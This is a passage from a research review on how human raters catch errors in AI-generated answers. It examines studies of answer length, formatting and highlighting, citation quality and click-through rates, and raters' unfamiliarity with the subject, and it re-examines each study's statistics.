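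The extra confidence people had with longer explanations didn't come with better judgment. The researchers calculated the probability that a person rates a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one (AUC), where 0.5 is guessing. It was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the bare line, and the Bayes factor favoured no difference by about four to one. Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, $d' = \sqrt{2}\,z(\text{AUC})$, which gives sensitivities of about 0.14 and 0.25, both close to zero. If these people had flagged every answer they thought more likely wrong than right, longer explanations would have led them to flag fewer answers, both wrong and right.

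Participants had little knowledge of their own with which to judge the explanations. They also answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, and they chose the same answer as the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed with the model, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. In the trivia experiment, the researchers told people not to look anything up. The ratings therefore show how believable an answer seemed before anyone checked it, which is closer to a measure of trust than of error detection.

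Explanations of different lengths also differed in content, because the model wrote each version from scratch. One short, hedged explanation about two colliding carts ended by supporting a different answer from the one it was meant to explain. A long explanation could add real reasons as well as words, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of padding.

Stated certainty also had a strong effect on raters' confidence, which rose from "not sure" to "somewhat sure" to "sure", with a Bayes factor over 100 for each step. Steyvers and colleagues then used the existing ratings to estimate what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence, meaning the probability the model assigned to its answer. They kept only the ratings where the wording happened to match, and AUC was 0.65 to 0.69, compared with 0.59 to 0.60 for the models' ordinary explanations. They chose the cut-offs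 between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" on the same data, which inflates the result. For GPT-3.5, AUC was 0.69 with the chosen cut-offs and averaged 0.65 across all the cut-offs they tried.

Matching the wording to the model's confidence did not make participants' own answers more accurate. Participants could better tell which of the model's answers were doubtful, but they had no better answers of their own. This matters less for raters, who often have to flag an answer but not correct it.

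### A test of short, medium and long answers

Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured error detection directly in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*. They paid 24 professionals in fields such as finance, consulting and healthcare US$70 an hour to judge GPT-5's answers to 15 questions adapted from the Watson–Glaser, a standard test of critical thinking. Each answer had a step-by-step analysis and a yes-or-no conclusion. Eight answers were correct, and in the other seven the researchers had changed the conclusion but not the reasoning.

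The answers ran from 42 to 150 words. After collecting them, the researchers sorted them by word count and called the lowest third short, the middle third medium and the highest third long. This table gives their estimates, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets, and the sensitivity that the estimates imply:

| Length | Wrong answers caught | Right answers flagged | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% (13–42%) | 29% (15–47%) | −0.12 |
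| Medium | 54% (36–71%) | 19% (12–28%) | 0.99 |
| Long | 31% (17–49%) | 21% (7–46%) | 0.32 |

Participants caught about twice as many wrong answers when the answers were of medium length as when they were short. They also flagged fewer right answers at medium length, so a general tendency to flag more doesn't explain the difference. With short answers, they couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones at all.

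The intervals are wide, though. If the estimates were independent, chance would produce a gap as large as the one between medium and short answers about one time in fifty, and a gap as large as the one between medium and long answers about one time in fourteen. Friedman and colleagues predicted in advance that medium answers would do best, which counts in favour of the finding. However, each question came with an answer of only one length, and the seven wrong answers were divided among three groups, an average of just over two per group. One unusually obvious contradiction in the medium group could explain much of its advantage. The statistical model allows for differences in question difficulty, but with so few questions it can't separate difficulty from length very well.

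The kind of error tested also limits how far the result generalizes. The reasoning led to one conclusion and the answer gave the other, so participants could catch the error by comparing the two. Some did, and one wrote that "the breakdown seems fine but then there is a switch at the end". Length might have quite a different effect on whether people catch an error in the middle of an argument.

These results don't contradict those of Steyvers and colleagues, partly because the two studies tested lengths that barely overlap. Every "short" answer in Friedman and colleagues' experiment had more words than the typical short explanation in Steyvers and colleagues' study. The longest answer in Friedman and colleagues' experiment had 150 words, while a chatbot's answer to an open question can easily run to several hundred. Neither study tested the lengths at which raters are most likely to get tired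 or start skimming.

### How extra text can expose an error or bury it

More text can help when it gives readers something they can test. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment with questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, which readers can answer from the text alone. The AI was right 60% of the time. People who saw its answer and a language model's explanation answered correctly on 47.5% of the questions the AI got wrong and 89.2% of those it got right. Their overall accuracy was 72.5%, compared with 48.5% for people who saw only the AI's answer and 55.5% for people who saw an expert's explanation.

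The results may differ from those of Steyvers and colleagues' experiment because readers can sometimes spot a bad argument in a logic question just by reading it, whereas an explanation of a trivia answer mostly adds claims that they can't verify either. Zhu and colleagues cite several studies in which AI explanations made people more likely to agree with a model, whether or not it was right. However, explanations did not increase over-reliance in a fact-checking study described in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). Participants also saw evidence about the claim, and they often used it to identify persuasive but misleading explanations.

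In longer outputs, the relevant part is harder to find, and a single error can go unnoticed among dozens of correct steps. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) surveyed nine experienced users of reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. After examining a chain that contained errors, many participants called such chains too long, repetitive and badly organised. Some could not connect premises to conclusions when the model had gone back and revised its reasoning.

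Together, these two effects could produce a pattern like Friedman and colleagues'. In an invented example, a rater scrutinises at most six sentences of any answer and reports every error found. A three-sentence answer shows so little reasoning that the rater finds only 25% of errors despite reading all of it closely. A six-sentence answer shows enough reasoning for the rater to find 55%. In a twelve-sentence answer, the errors are just as visible, but the rater scrutinises only half of the text, so the detection rate drops to 0.5 × 0.55, or about 28%. The best length therefore depends on how much reasoning a reader needs to see the error and how much text the reader is willing to scrutinise.

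Longer answers also tend to contain more errors, which makes the effect of length harder to measure. If an answer has two errors and a rater has an independent 30% chance of catching each, the chance of catching at least one is 51%. A rater could therefore reject more long answers than short ones and still miss 70% of the errors in both. An experimenter who records only whether the rater rejected the answer will conclude that length helps raters catch errors.

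### Highlighting the important facts

Layout is easier to isolate than length because researchers can change it without changing the words. *HoT* (2025) introduces a method in which a model repeats the question with its key facts highlighted, then highlights the same facts where it uses them in the answer. To test the effect on readers, the researchers took 120 such answers, half of them wrong, to arithmetic and reading-comprehension questions and made a copy of each without the highlights. Each of 63 students saw ten answers, either all highlighted or all plain, and had up to two minutes for each.

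| Version | Wrong answers caught | Right answers flagged | Average time | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 72.2% | 21.2% | 62 seconds | 1.39 | 0.11 |
| Highlighted | 54.8% | 15.5% | 47 seconds | 1.14 | 0.45 |

Highlighting lowered the detection rate by 17 points. If the two groups were of similar size, chance would produce such a gap about one time in a hundred. Students with highlights were also faster, so they may have checked less.

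Most of the change seems to come from raters being more reluctant to flag anything, since $c$ rose much more than $d'$ fell. This interpretation depends on the drop in false alarms from 21.2% to 15.5%, which could easily be due to chance. If false alarms didn't really drop, sensitivity fell more than the $d'$ values in the table indicate.

The paper recommends highlights anyway because models are right more often than wrong. For ordinary users, the arithmetic supports this. At these rates, highlights improve people's overall accuracy whenever the model is right more than about 75% of the time. If it is right 90% of the time, people would judge 81.5% of answers correctly with highlights and 78.2% without. But they would also miss 45% of the wrong answers instead of 28%, so highlights are a poor choice for a developer who is paying raters to find errors.

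### Six ways of writing out the reasoning

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, compared six formats for presenting a model's reasoning. They had GPT-5 solve problems in arithmetic, logic and factual question-answering, and kept only the 27 that it solved correctly in every format. They then inserted one error at a known place in some of the solutions. The participants, 50 people recruited in university classes, said for each problem which step was wrong, that there was no error, or that they could not tell.

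| Format | Errors flagged | Right step chosen, when people chose a step | Sound solutions flagged | Votes for most helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step text | 22 of 24 | 21 of 22 | 2 of 26 | 11 |
| Plan, then solution | 23 of 24 | 12 of 21 | 5 of 26 | 13 |
| Subproblems solved in order | 24 of 26 | 19 of 21 | 5 of 24 | 11 |
| General template, then solution | 26 of 27 | 12 of 23 | 4 of 23 | 7 |
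| Several solutions with a majority vote | 43 of 46 | 30 of 41 | 13 of 104 | 0 |
| Direct answer | 25 of 26 | 15 of 25 | 3 of 24 | 3 |

People who read plain steps located the error in 95.5% of the cases where they picked a step, and raised false alarms on 7.7% of sound solutions. For the plan-then-solve format, which received the most votes, the figures were 57.1% and 19.2%. (Five people saw no difference in helpfulness between the formats.)

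The format affected whether people could locate an error much more than whether they noticed one. Counting answers of "cannot determine", people noticed errors almost equally often in every format, between 92% and 96% of the time. Plan-then-solve had a slightly higher rate than plain steps and similar sensitivity, with a $d'$ of about 2.6 against 2.8. Perhaps a plan makes errors harder to locate because it describes a step that the solution then carries out, so a reader who senses something wrong has two places where the error could be.

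The high detection rates may come from the design. Each participant saw the same problem in all six formats, some with an error and some without, so participants could spot an error by noticing that two versions disagreed. A rater who sees only one version can't make that comparison. Because detection was so close to 100%, the experiment also had little room to show that a format makes errors harder to notice.

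Some of the percentages mean very little because the counts are small. The gap in false alarms comes from three extra flags, and a gap that large would occur by chance about two times in five. The gap in location is much harder to explain by chance, although the difference between two of six formats will look larger if the pair is chosen after seeing the results.

Lim and colleagues also introduced errors unevenly. On the factual questions, only the subproblem and template formats contained errors. Errors in the plain steps and plan-then-solve formats appeared only in arithmetic and logic problems, so this doesn't affect the comparison of error location between those two. But the template format's low score is harder to interpret, because some of its errors were in factual questions. GPT-5 also wrote each format from a different prompt, so the formats differ in wording, detail and length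 as well as layout.

The researchers conclude that simpler text supports checking better than the more structured formats people prefer, but their results are mixed. Breaking a problem into subproblems is also a structured format, and people located 90.5% of the errors in it. Participants preferred plan-then-solve to plain steps by only two votes. When the survey asked which format made errors easiest to detect, 16 people chose plain steps and six chose plan-then-solve, so many participants seem to have understood which format helped them find mistakes. Plan-then-solve came first, with 16 votes, when the survey asked which format made people most confident in deciding whether to trust the reasoning.

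### Layouts built for checking

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) showed 125 students solutions to school-level maths problems in one of four formats, and plain step-by-step text did worst. The other three formats were interactive. One split the text into steps that students could page through, with each quantity in its own colour. Another turned the solution into lines of simplified computer code, and the last drew it as a diagram with arrows from each value to the next. All three kept the problem and a summary of its numbers visible next to the solution.

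| Format | Solutions judged correctly | Wrong step located | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 65 seconds |
| Coloured steps | 80.6% | 79.3% | 60 seconds |
| Code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60 seconds |
| Diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 58 seconds |

Each student saw nine flawed solutions and one correct one. Someone who marked all ten as wrong without reading them would have scored 90%, better than the average in any group. The first column is therefore mostly a detection rate, and about 31 correct solutions per format are too few to measure false alarms well. The interactive formats might simply have made students more willing to say "wrong".

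The second column makes that explanation less likely. The solutions had four to seven steps, so a student who flagged every solution and guessed which step was wrong would rarely be right. Students' scores for locating the error improved by 13 to 19 points, more than their overall judgments did, which suggests that they actually found more of the errors.

However, the paper gives the same test result, to two decimals, for differences between formats in accuracy, location and time. Three separate measures would hardly ever match so closely, so at least two of the figures are probably copying mistakes. The direct comparisons with plain text are more reliable. For accuracy, they range from weak evidence for the coloured steps ($p$ = 0.047) to fairly strong evidence for the diagram ($p$ = 0.003). None of the differences in time is statistically significant.

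The experiment also doesn't show which feature helped, because the interactive formats combined colours, a summary, a second panel and a new way of showing the steps. The summary alone might account for much of the gain, since it lets a student check whether a number in the solution matches the problem without searching for it.

### Why plain text can win one comparison and lose another

Plain steps were the best format in Lim and colleagues' experiment and the worst in Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues', but the formats they were compared with had different purposes. Lim and colleagues used formats that other researchers had invented to help language models reach correct answers. A plan or a template may help the model do that, but it gives the reader more text to compare with the solution. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues designed their formats to help people check solutions. Their diagram shows where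 each number came from, which is often what a reader needs to know to spot a wrong one.

This fits the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, which suggest that over-reliance depends on how much effort checking takes. Highlighting a path reduced over-reliance more than describing the same path in words. Layout should help when it makes a check easier, and hurt when it adds more to check or makes checking seem unnecessary. The highlights in *HoT* show which facts the model used but not whether it used them correctly, so a wrong sum looks as well supported as a right one if the model has highlighted the numbers it added.

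Coloured steps came with higher error detection in Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, while coloured facts came with lower detection in *HoT*, so colour alone doesn't determine whether raters catch errors. The two studies differ in other ways that could also explain their results. Students in the *HoT* experiment had two minutes per answer and saw about as many right answers as wrong ones, while the other students had no time limit and saw almost only wrong ones. People who keep finding errors learn to expect them, and may then use colours to search for errors rather than as a reason to relax. No experiment has tested this by showing the same layout with different proportions of wrong answers.

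### What people vote for

There is far more evidence on which answers raters prefer than on whether they catch errors. In Chatbot Arena (now LMArena), the best-known online arena, visitors ask a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In 2024 its researchers introduced "style control", which adds differences in length and formatting to the statistical model that turns votes into rankings. The rankings changed, but this could not show whether voters were biased towards longer and more formatted answers or whether those answers were better.

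Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, extended the method to about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. They measured each feature in standard deviations of the difference between the two answers. With the other measured features and the models' identities held constant, one standard deviation more bold text was associated with 11.0% higher odds of winning, and one standard deviation more length with 8.3% higher odds. If two answers were otherwise evenly matched, this would raise the chance of winning from 50% to about 53% for bold text and 52% for length.

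Such small advantages can still change a model's rank substantially when many competitors are close together. Adjusting for formatting alone moved one Mistral model from 3rd place to 24th. The full adjustment, which also covered length and language, shifted 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. Zilinskas and colleagues found no sign that the adjusted rankings measured ability better, so they recommend publishing both versions. Length, bold text, headings and lists also tend to occur together, and the estimate for each shrinks when the others are included, so it isn't possible to determine precisely how much each contributes.

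Controlled comparisons can give weaker results. In a small check in *Judging the Judges* (2026), two people compared 30 pairs of answers, each with one version in markdown (headings, bold text and lists) and one without. They preferred the formatted version in 57% of their 60 verdicts, which could easily be due to chance. Four of the five language models that judged the same pairs favoured formatting by 17 to 40 points more than the people did.

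These votes don't record whether the voter noticed an error, so a feature that wins votes may hide errors, expose them or do neither. *compar:IA* (2026), the arena's description of its data, warns that some users may not read both answers carefully and may judge by length, tone or formatting instead.

In studies that measured both preference and error detection, the formats people preferred sometimes, but not always, helped them find errors. In Lim and colleagues' experiment, the format with the most votes was among the worst for locating errors. In the experiment by Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, students were most satisfied with the diagram, which also had the highest detection rate. In the LSAT experiment, the explanations that helped people most also received the highest ratings for clarity and trust. A developer therefore can't infer from a layout's popularity whether it is good or bad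 for checking.

### Neither cue has a consistent direction

Length seems to make people more confident in an answer, at least when they know little about the subject. In the one small experiment that measured its effect on detection, people detected errors best in medium-length answers. Layout raised detection in one experiment and lowered it in another, and in a third it mainly changed whether people could locate the error. These results don't support assuming that raters are more likely to miss errors in every long or heavily formatted answer.

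A better predictor would be whether the rater can use the added text or formatting to check the wrong claim. A worked calculation lets a rater catch a wrong total, but three more paragraphs about a historical figure don't help a rater catch a wrong death date if they don't know the right one. An experimenter could test this by making two longer versions of one flawed answer, adding reasoning that exposes the error to one and the same number of words of true but irrelevant text to the other. If this account is right, raters should catch the error more often in the first version than in the original answer, and less often in the second.

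## Citations and links

A citation could lead raters to miss an error by making the claim look supported, but it could also help them catch the error by making the claim easier to check. Only raters who open the link get that help, while the appearance of support can affect anyone who sees the citation.

Let $k$ be the share of flawed answers for which raters open the source. Let $o$ be the detection rate when they open it, $u$ the rate when they don't, and $b$ the rate when the answer has no citation. The detection rate for cited answers is then $ko + (1-k)u$. If opening the source helps, so that $o > u$, citations raise detection overall when

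$$k > \frac{b-u}{o-u}.$$

Suppose raters catch 20% of errors in uncited answers, 15% in cited answers when they don't open a source, and 40% when they do. Citations then improve detection only if raters open a source for more than 20% of cited answers. If they do so for 10%, detection falls to 17.5%, and if they do so for 30%, it rises to 22.5%.

### An experiment with clickable sources

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured how often people accept wrong answers with and without sources. They asked 308 US adults eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question came with a response from a fictional AI system called Theta. The response was right or wrong, had an explanation or none, and had three clickable sources or none. Each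 participant saw all eight combinations once. Participants could open the links, but the researchers asked them not to search elsewhere.

In this table, "accepted" means that the participant's final answer agreed with Theta's. The last column again counts disagreement as flagging an error.

| Theta's answer came with | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Approximate $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
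| Neither | 78.2% | 67.2% | −0.33 |
| Explanation only | 82.8% | 78.2% | −0.17 |
| Sources only | 68.2% | 73.4% | 0.15 |
| Explanation and sources | 76.9% | 79.9% | 0.10 |

People accepted bare wrong answers more often than bare right ones because the researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong, so the false answers were more plausible.

When answers had no explanation, adding sources reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 10 points and raised acceptance of right ones by 6. People therefore became better at telling the two apart, rather than just more suspicious. Explanations mainly made people accept more of both right and wrong answers. When answers had an explanation, adding sources reduced acceptance of wrong ones by only 6 points, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in fifteen. Chatbots usually explain their answers, so this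 smaller effect is probably more realistic.

Adding sources to wrong answers that had no explanation led participants to accept fewer of them, but it raised the average rating of the answers' justification from 2.81 to 3.90 on a seven-point scale. It also raised participants' confidence in their own final answers from 4.92 to 5.43.

People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself (69.7%) than when it was consistent (83.3%). Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes Brazil's share about half. The researchers did not plant the contradictions, so those three questions may also have been easier in other ways.

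### How often people open sources

Participants opened at least one source on 26% of the answers that had any. Of the 308 people, 189 never opened one, and 45 did so every time. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues also report accuracy separately for answers with opened and unopened sources, which gives these rates:

| | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Approximate $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
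| Opened a source | 37.0% | 18.3% | 0.57 |
| Had sources but opened none | 24.2% | 25.2% | −0.03 |
| Had no sources | 19.5% | 27.3% | −0.26 |

The second row shows slightly more rejected wrong answers than the third, though the difference could be due to chance. If unopened links made people more gullible, the second row should show fewer. The experiment therefore provides no evidence of that effect, but it doesn't rule it out, because people chose whether to open links, and some who opened none may already have known the answer.

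People who opened a source still accepted 63% of the wrong answers, even though the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Each of the three links led to a whole web page, so a participant could easily open one and miss the relevant sentence. Reading online can also make people more confident in a false claim, as the next section describes.

People open more sources when someone is watching. In a smaller study for the same paper, 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud on a video call. They opened sources 64% of the time. One question was how many grains of rice would end up on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on every square. ChatGPT used the wrong board size, and one participant accepted its answer at first, then found the mistake after checking the sources.

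Other studies found even less checking than the online experiment did. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems, which is close to what raters do. The students used ChatGPT's references the most, but they hovered over only about 22% of them and clicked on about 12%. They still mostly rated their satisfaction above 4 out of 5. Twelve students are too few for a precise estimate, but they evidently didn't open most sources even when explicitly asked to judge accuracy.

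People describe themselves as more careful than the click rates suggest. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, surveyed 1,000 US adults who use AI at least monthly, and only 39 said they never verify a chatbot's answers. The survey covered all kinds of verification in everyday use, so it doesn't strictly contradict the click rates, but it suggests that developers who want to know whether raters open sources should log their clicks instead of asking them.

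### Do citations make people trust an answer more?

Several experiments measured trust in cited answers but not whether people caught errors. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. Depending on their group, they saw zero, one or five citations. Some participants got citations to web pages relevant to the answer, and others got random pages that the system had found for earlier participants' questions.

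Average trust was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. In a regression that controlled for demographics, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points and random ones by about 0.13. The analysis treats each person's ten ratings as if they came from ten different people, so the results are less statistically significant than reported. The gain from random citations is probably too small to distinguish from zero.

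The 0.27-point gap in average trust between relevant and random citations is also suspicious. Each citation appeared as a bare number, and people had to hover over it to see the web address, which they did for only 9.8% of cited answers. The other 90% looked the same whether the citations were relevant or random. To produce the gap, random citations would have had to lower trust by nearly three points on each answer that people checked. But the checked answers averaged 7.55, about 0.6 below the average for all cited answers. Much of the gap may therefore come from chance differences between the people in the two groups.

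In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran a much larger experiment in which 4,927 US adults read Google's AI-written summaries on nine topics, such as gun control and vaccine schedules. They averaged five ratings, including each summary's accuracy and believability, into a trust score from 1 to 7. Adding reference links raised trust by 0.091 points and willingness to share the summary by 0.121. Both effects are statistically significant but very small.

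For seven of the topics, the researchers also made versions of the summaries in which they replaced one link with a broken or irrelevant one and left the text unchanged. This changed trust by −0.021 points, with a rough 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.01. People who had links spent about six seconds longer on each page than people who had none, but the researchers found no sign that people noticed the bad links. The experiment didn't test whether people would also overlook a false claim, or an answer whose links all fail.

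The closest 2026 experiment, by Warren and colleagues, did not reproduce the gain in trust that Li and Aral found. Each of 5,151 people saw one screenshot of a chatbot's right or wrong answer about plant care, physics or a drug dose. Some screenshots showed source icons, some showed confidence indicators, and some showed neither. Participants could not open the sources, so the design isolates the effect of seeing the icons. Source icons did not significantly change perceived accuracy or trust compared with no indicator. However, each participant rated only one answer, so the study could easily have missed an effect as small as Li and Aral's.

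Participants barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, rating their accuracy 3.78 and 3.63 out of 5 on average, a gap of 0.16 standard deviations. One wrong answer recommended starting a blood-pressure drug at five times the dose in the right answer. People who can't judge a claim themselves need to open the source, but participants couldn't because they were shown screenshots.

### How often citations fail

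*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on three requirements for a useful citation: the link works, the page is on the right topic, and the page supports the claim. The models wrote reports answering research questions, and a language model compared each cited claim with its source. For the leading models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to relevant pages, but the sources supported only 39% to 77% of the claims.

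The failure rates may be somewhat too high. The researchers counted a claim as unsupported if the judge was uncertain, and they applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. Other methods give different results. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark in which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) cites another in which it ranged from 40% to 80%. Newer models have also replaced the models that Onweller and colleagues tested.

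The order of the three requirements matters because the most common failure is also the hardest to notice. Readers can spot a broken link by clicking it and an irrelevant page by glancing at it, but to check support they have to find and read the right passage. For GPT-5.4, every link worked and 94% of the pages were relevant, but only 48% of the claims had support. Out of 100 cited claims, about 46 would link to a relevant page that doesn't support them.

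How many of the 52 a rater would find depends on how many sources they open and how carefully they read them. In the following table, the careful reader recognises an invented 80% of the unsupported claims whose sources they open. The skimmer notices a problem only when a page is on the wrong topic.

| Share of sources opened | Found by a careful reader | Found by a skimmer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (hovering in Ding and colleagues' experiment) | 4 of 52 | 1 of 52 |
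| 25% (online experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues) | 10 of 52 | 2 of 52 |
| 64% (their think-aloud study) | 27 of 52 | 4 of 52 |
| 100% | 42 of 52 | 6 of 52 |

At a realistic click rate of 25%, the careful reader misses about 42 unsupported claims and the skimmer about 50. These figures understate the misses, because 25% is the share of answers for which people opened at least one source. If they opened only one of three sources each time, the careful reader would find about 3 unsupported claims instead of 10.

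Better citations would reduce the number of unsupported claims that raters miss but wouldn't by themselves raise the share that raters find. If only 26 of the 100 claims were unsupported, the careful reader who opens a quarter of the sources would find about 5 of them, the same 20% as before.

A report that looks more thorough can have worse citations. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on GPT-5.4's searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17%. The links still worked and the pages were still relevant, so someone who only skimmed the sources would have seen little difference.

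### When a citation is evidence

The presence of a citation is a surface feature, like tone or bold text, but whether the source supports the claim is part of the content, and a rater usually has to open the source to find out. A rater who trusts a claim more because a reliable source supports it is reasoning well, since a good citation is evidence.

Like tone, the presence of sources can be a reasonable cue if it tracks accuracy. In the experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 29 participants wrote that they had sometimes rejected Theta's answer because it had no sources. That rule couldn't help them, because the researchers had given sources to right and wrong answers equally often. An interview participant in Warren and colleagues' research said that a link "makes it seem like they actually went in and did research". This is a fair inference about a person who cites a source after reading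 it, but in Ding and colleagues' experiment the system wrote the answer first and then searched for pages to cite.

A link's web address gives readers some information about the quality of a source, beyond the fact that one is cited, because they can recognise a government site or a social network without opening the page. But the address may be only a weak sign of whether an answer is accurate. According to the Miami Herald, an analysis by the company Oumi found that Google's AI summaries cited Facebook in 5% of accurate answers and 7% of inaccurate ones. If 9% of all answers are wrong, a Facebook link raises the chance of an error only to about 12%.

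A model's answers can become more accurate while its links become less useful for checking them. Search Engine Land reports that Oumi tested 4,326 Google searches and found that the accuracy of AI Overviews rose from 85% to 91% after Google upgraded the underlying model from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. Over the same period, the share of correct answers whose links didn't fully support them rose from 37% to 56%, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*.

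This creates a problem for raters who do open sources. At the later rates, about 51 of every 100 answers would be right but not fully supported by their sources, and 9 would be wrong. A rater who flagged every answer without full support would flag at most 60, and at least 85% of those flags would be on right answers. Those flags on right answers are false alarms if the rater's job is to find false claims, but correct if it is to find bad citations, so a rating form needs to ask about the two separately.

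None of these experiments varied all three of whether the answer had citations, how good they were, and whether the answer was correct. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues used only good sources, and Li and Aral changed the links but not the text. A more complete experiment would show people the same wrong answer with no source, with one that contradicts it, with one that is on topic but doesn't settle the question, and with one that doesn't exist. It would also include versions with the right answer, to measure false-alarm rates. The source that doesn't settle the question would be the most informative, because it resembles the most common failure in Onweller and colleagues' data.

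### Putting the evidence next to the claim

If the main obstacle is the effort of opening and reading a page, an interface can reduce that effort. People interviewed by Warren and colleagues preferred to see excerpts from sources, which would show them exactly what supported each claim. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested a similar idea for chatbots that analyse data, using citations that opened a small window with the steps and results behind a claim. Compared with no explanation, these citations led people to rate correct claims as more accurate and incorrect claims as less accurate. The researchers measured perceived accuracy and did not ask people to flag errors, but this result is better evidence that citations help people catch errors than a general rise in trust would be.

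Passages from the source seem to help people check answers better than a model's explanation of those passages. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) measured error detection directly and compared people who were given only the source document, passages the system had retrieved from it, or a language model's explanation. The explanation increased trust and reliance and was associated with poorer detection of the AI's errors. The retrieved passages reduced reliance, but people who saw them tended to rely too little on answers that combined several pieces of information. Someone who sees only a few passages may reject a correct answer because the rest of its support is elsewhere in the document.

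Trusting a model less doesn't necessarily change how people use its answers. *PaperTrail* (2026), an interface for questions about research papers, links each claim to its evidence. In a test with 26 people, it lowered trust in the model by 0.44 standard deviations compared with a baseline interface, but made no significant difference to how much people relied on the model's answers, perhaps partly because they had too little time to edit them.

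## Unfamiliar subject matter

A source passage helps raters only if they can understand it. Someone who has never studied law can compare a chatbot's summary of a court ruling with the ruling itself and still not see that the summary is wrong.

Unfamiliarity differs from tone, length, layout and citations because it depends on the rater as well as the text. Tax law, for example, is unfamiliar to most chemists but routine for an accountant. Experimenters can make an answer more assertive without changing its content, but they can't make its subject less familiar by rewriting it. Most researchers instead compare people with different training, who also differ in other ways, or compare topics, which also differ in difficulty. Teaching the subject to a random half of the participants would avoid both problems, but it takes time.

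### Three reasons for a miss

Suppose a model recommends too high a dose of a drug. A rater may miss the error because they don't know the right dose. The problem may also be hard for anyone, for example if the right dose depends on details that even pharmacists weigh differently. Or the rater may be a pharmacist who remembers a lower dose but defers to the model, assuming its answer reflects a newer guideline.

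Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and neglect evidence against it. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning.

Each cause needs a different remedy. Reference material helps a rater who lacks knowledge, except perhaps with omissions, which leave no claim to look up. A problem that is hard for everyone may need several specialists. A rater who defers to the model could write down an answer before seeing the model's. This also helps researchers identify deference, because a rater who abandons a right answer for the model's wrong one didn't simply lack the knowledge, though some of those right answers will have been lucky guesses.

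### Misses on familiar ground

Older studies show that people miss many errors even without a large gap in knowledge. In Saunders and colleagues' 2022 study, raters missed over half of the critical errors in summaries, although they could compare each summary with the original text and so needed little outside knowledge. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2023, final version 2024), Kabir and colleagues found incorrect information in 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions. Programmers in a small user study overlooked the misinformation 39% of the time.

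Both studies used long-outdated models, so their error rates are a poor guide to current systems. The raters' failure to catch errors is harder to dismiss, because the experienced programmers in McAleese and colleagues' 2024 study also caught far fewer errors than the critic models did.

### Twenty minutes of research per question

The most thorough test on unfamiliar topics comes from Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*. They study scalable oversight, the search for ways for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Their questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into the constructed language Lojban. Each question had two possible answers, and specialists had verified the right one.

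In the main experiment, 106 British freelancers each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they first gave a probability for each possible answer. They then read an answer and argument from GPT-4, which they knew was right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and gave new probabilities. After about 20 minutes of online research without AI tools, they gave their final probabilities. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions, or 75%.

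A random half of the participants also got six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. For the Lojban sentences, one suggestion was to look up the exact meaning of a verb. The control group saw only the answer and the argument.

The control group averaged 74% correct and the group with research questions 73%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Specialists reviewed the research questions for GPT-4's 12 wrong answers and thought that only 39% would point a non-expert in a useful direction. Among the questions GPT-4 had marked as high priority, the figure was still only 55%.

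More worryingly, people became more confident in GPT-4's answer when they read it, and more confident again after their research, even when the answer was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so they noticed some sign of the errors. The extended version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (2025), reports the same pattern even in a second wave of 39 participants, who earned $17.50 per question plus a $15 bonus for a correct answer.

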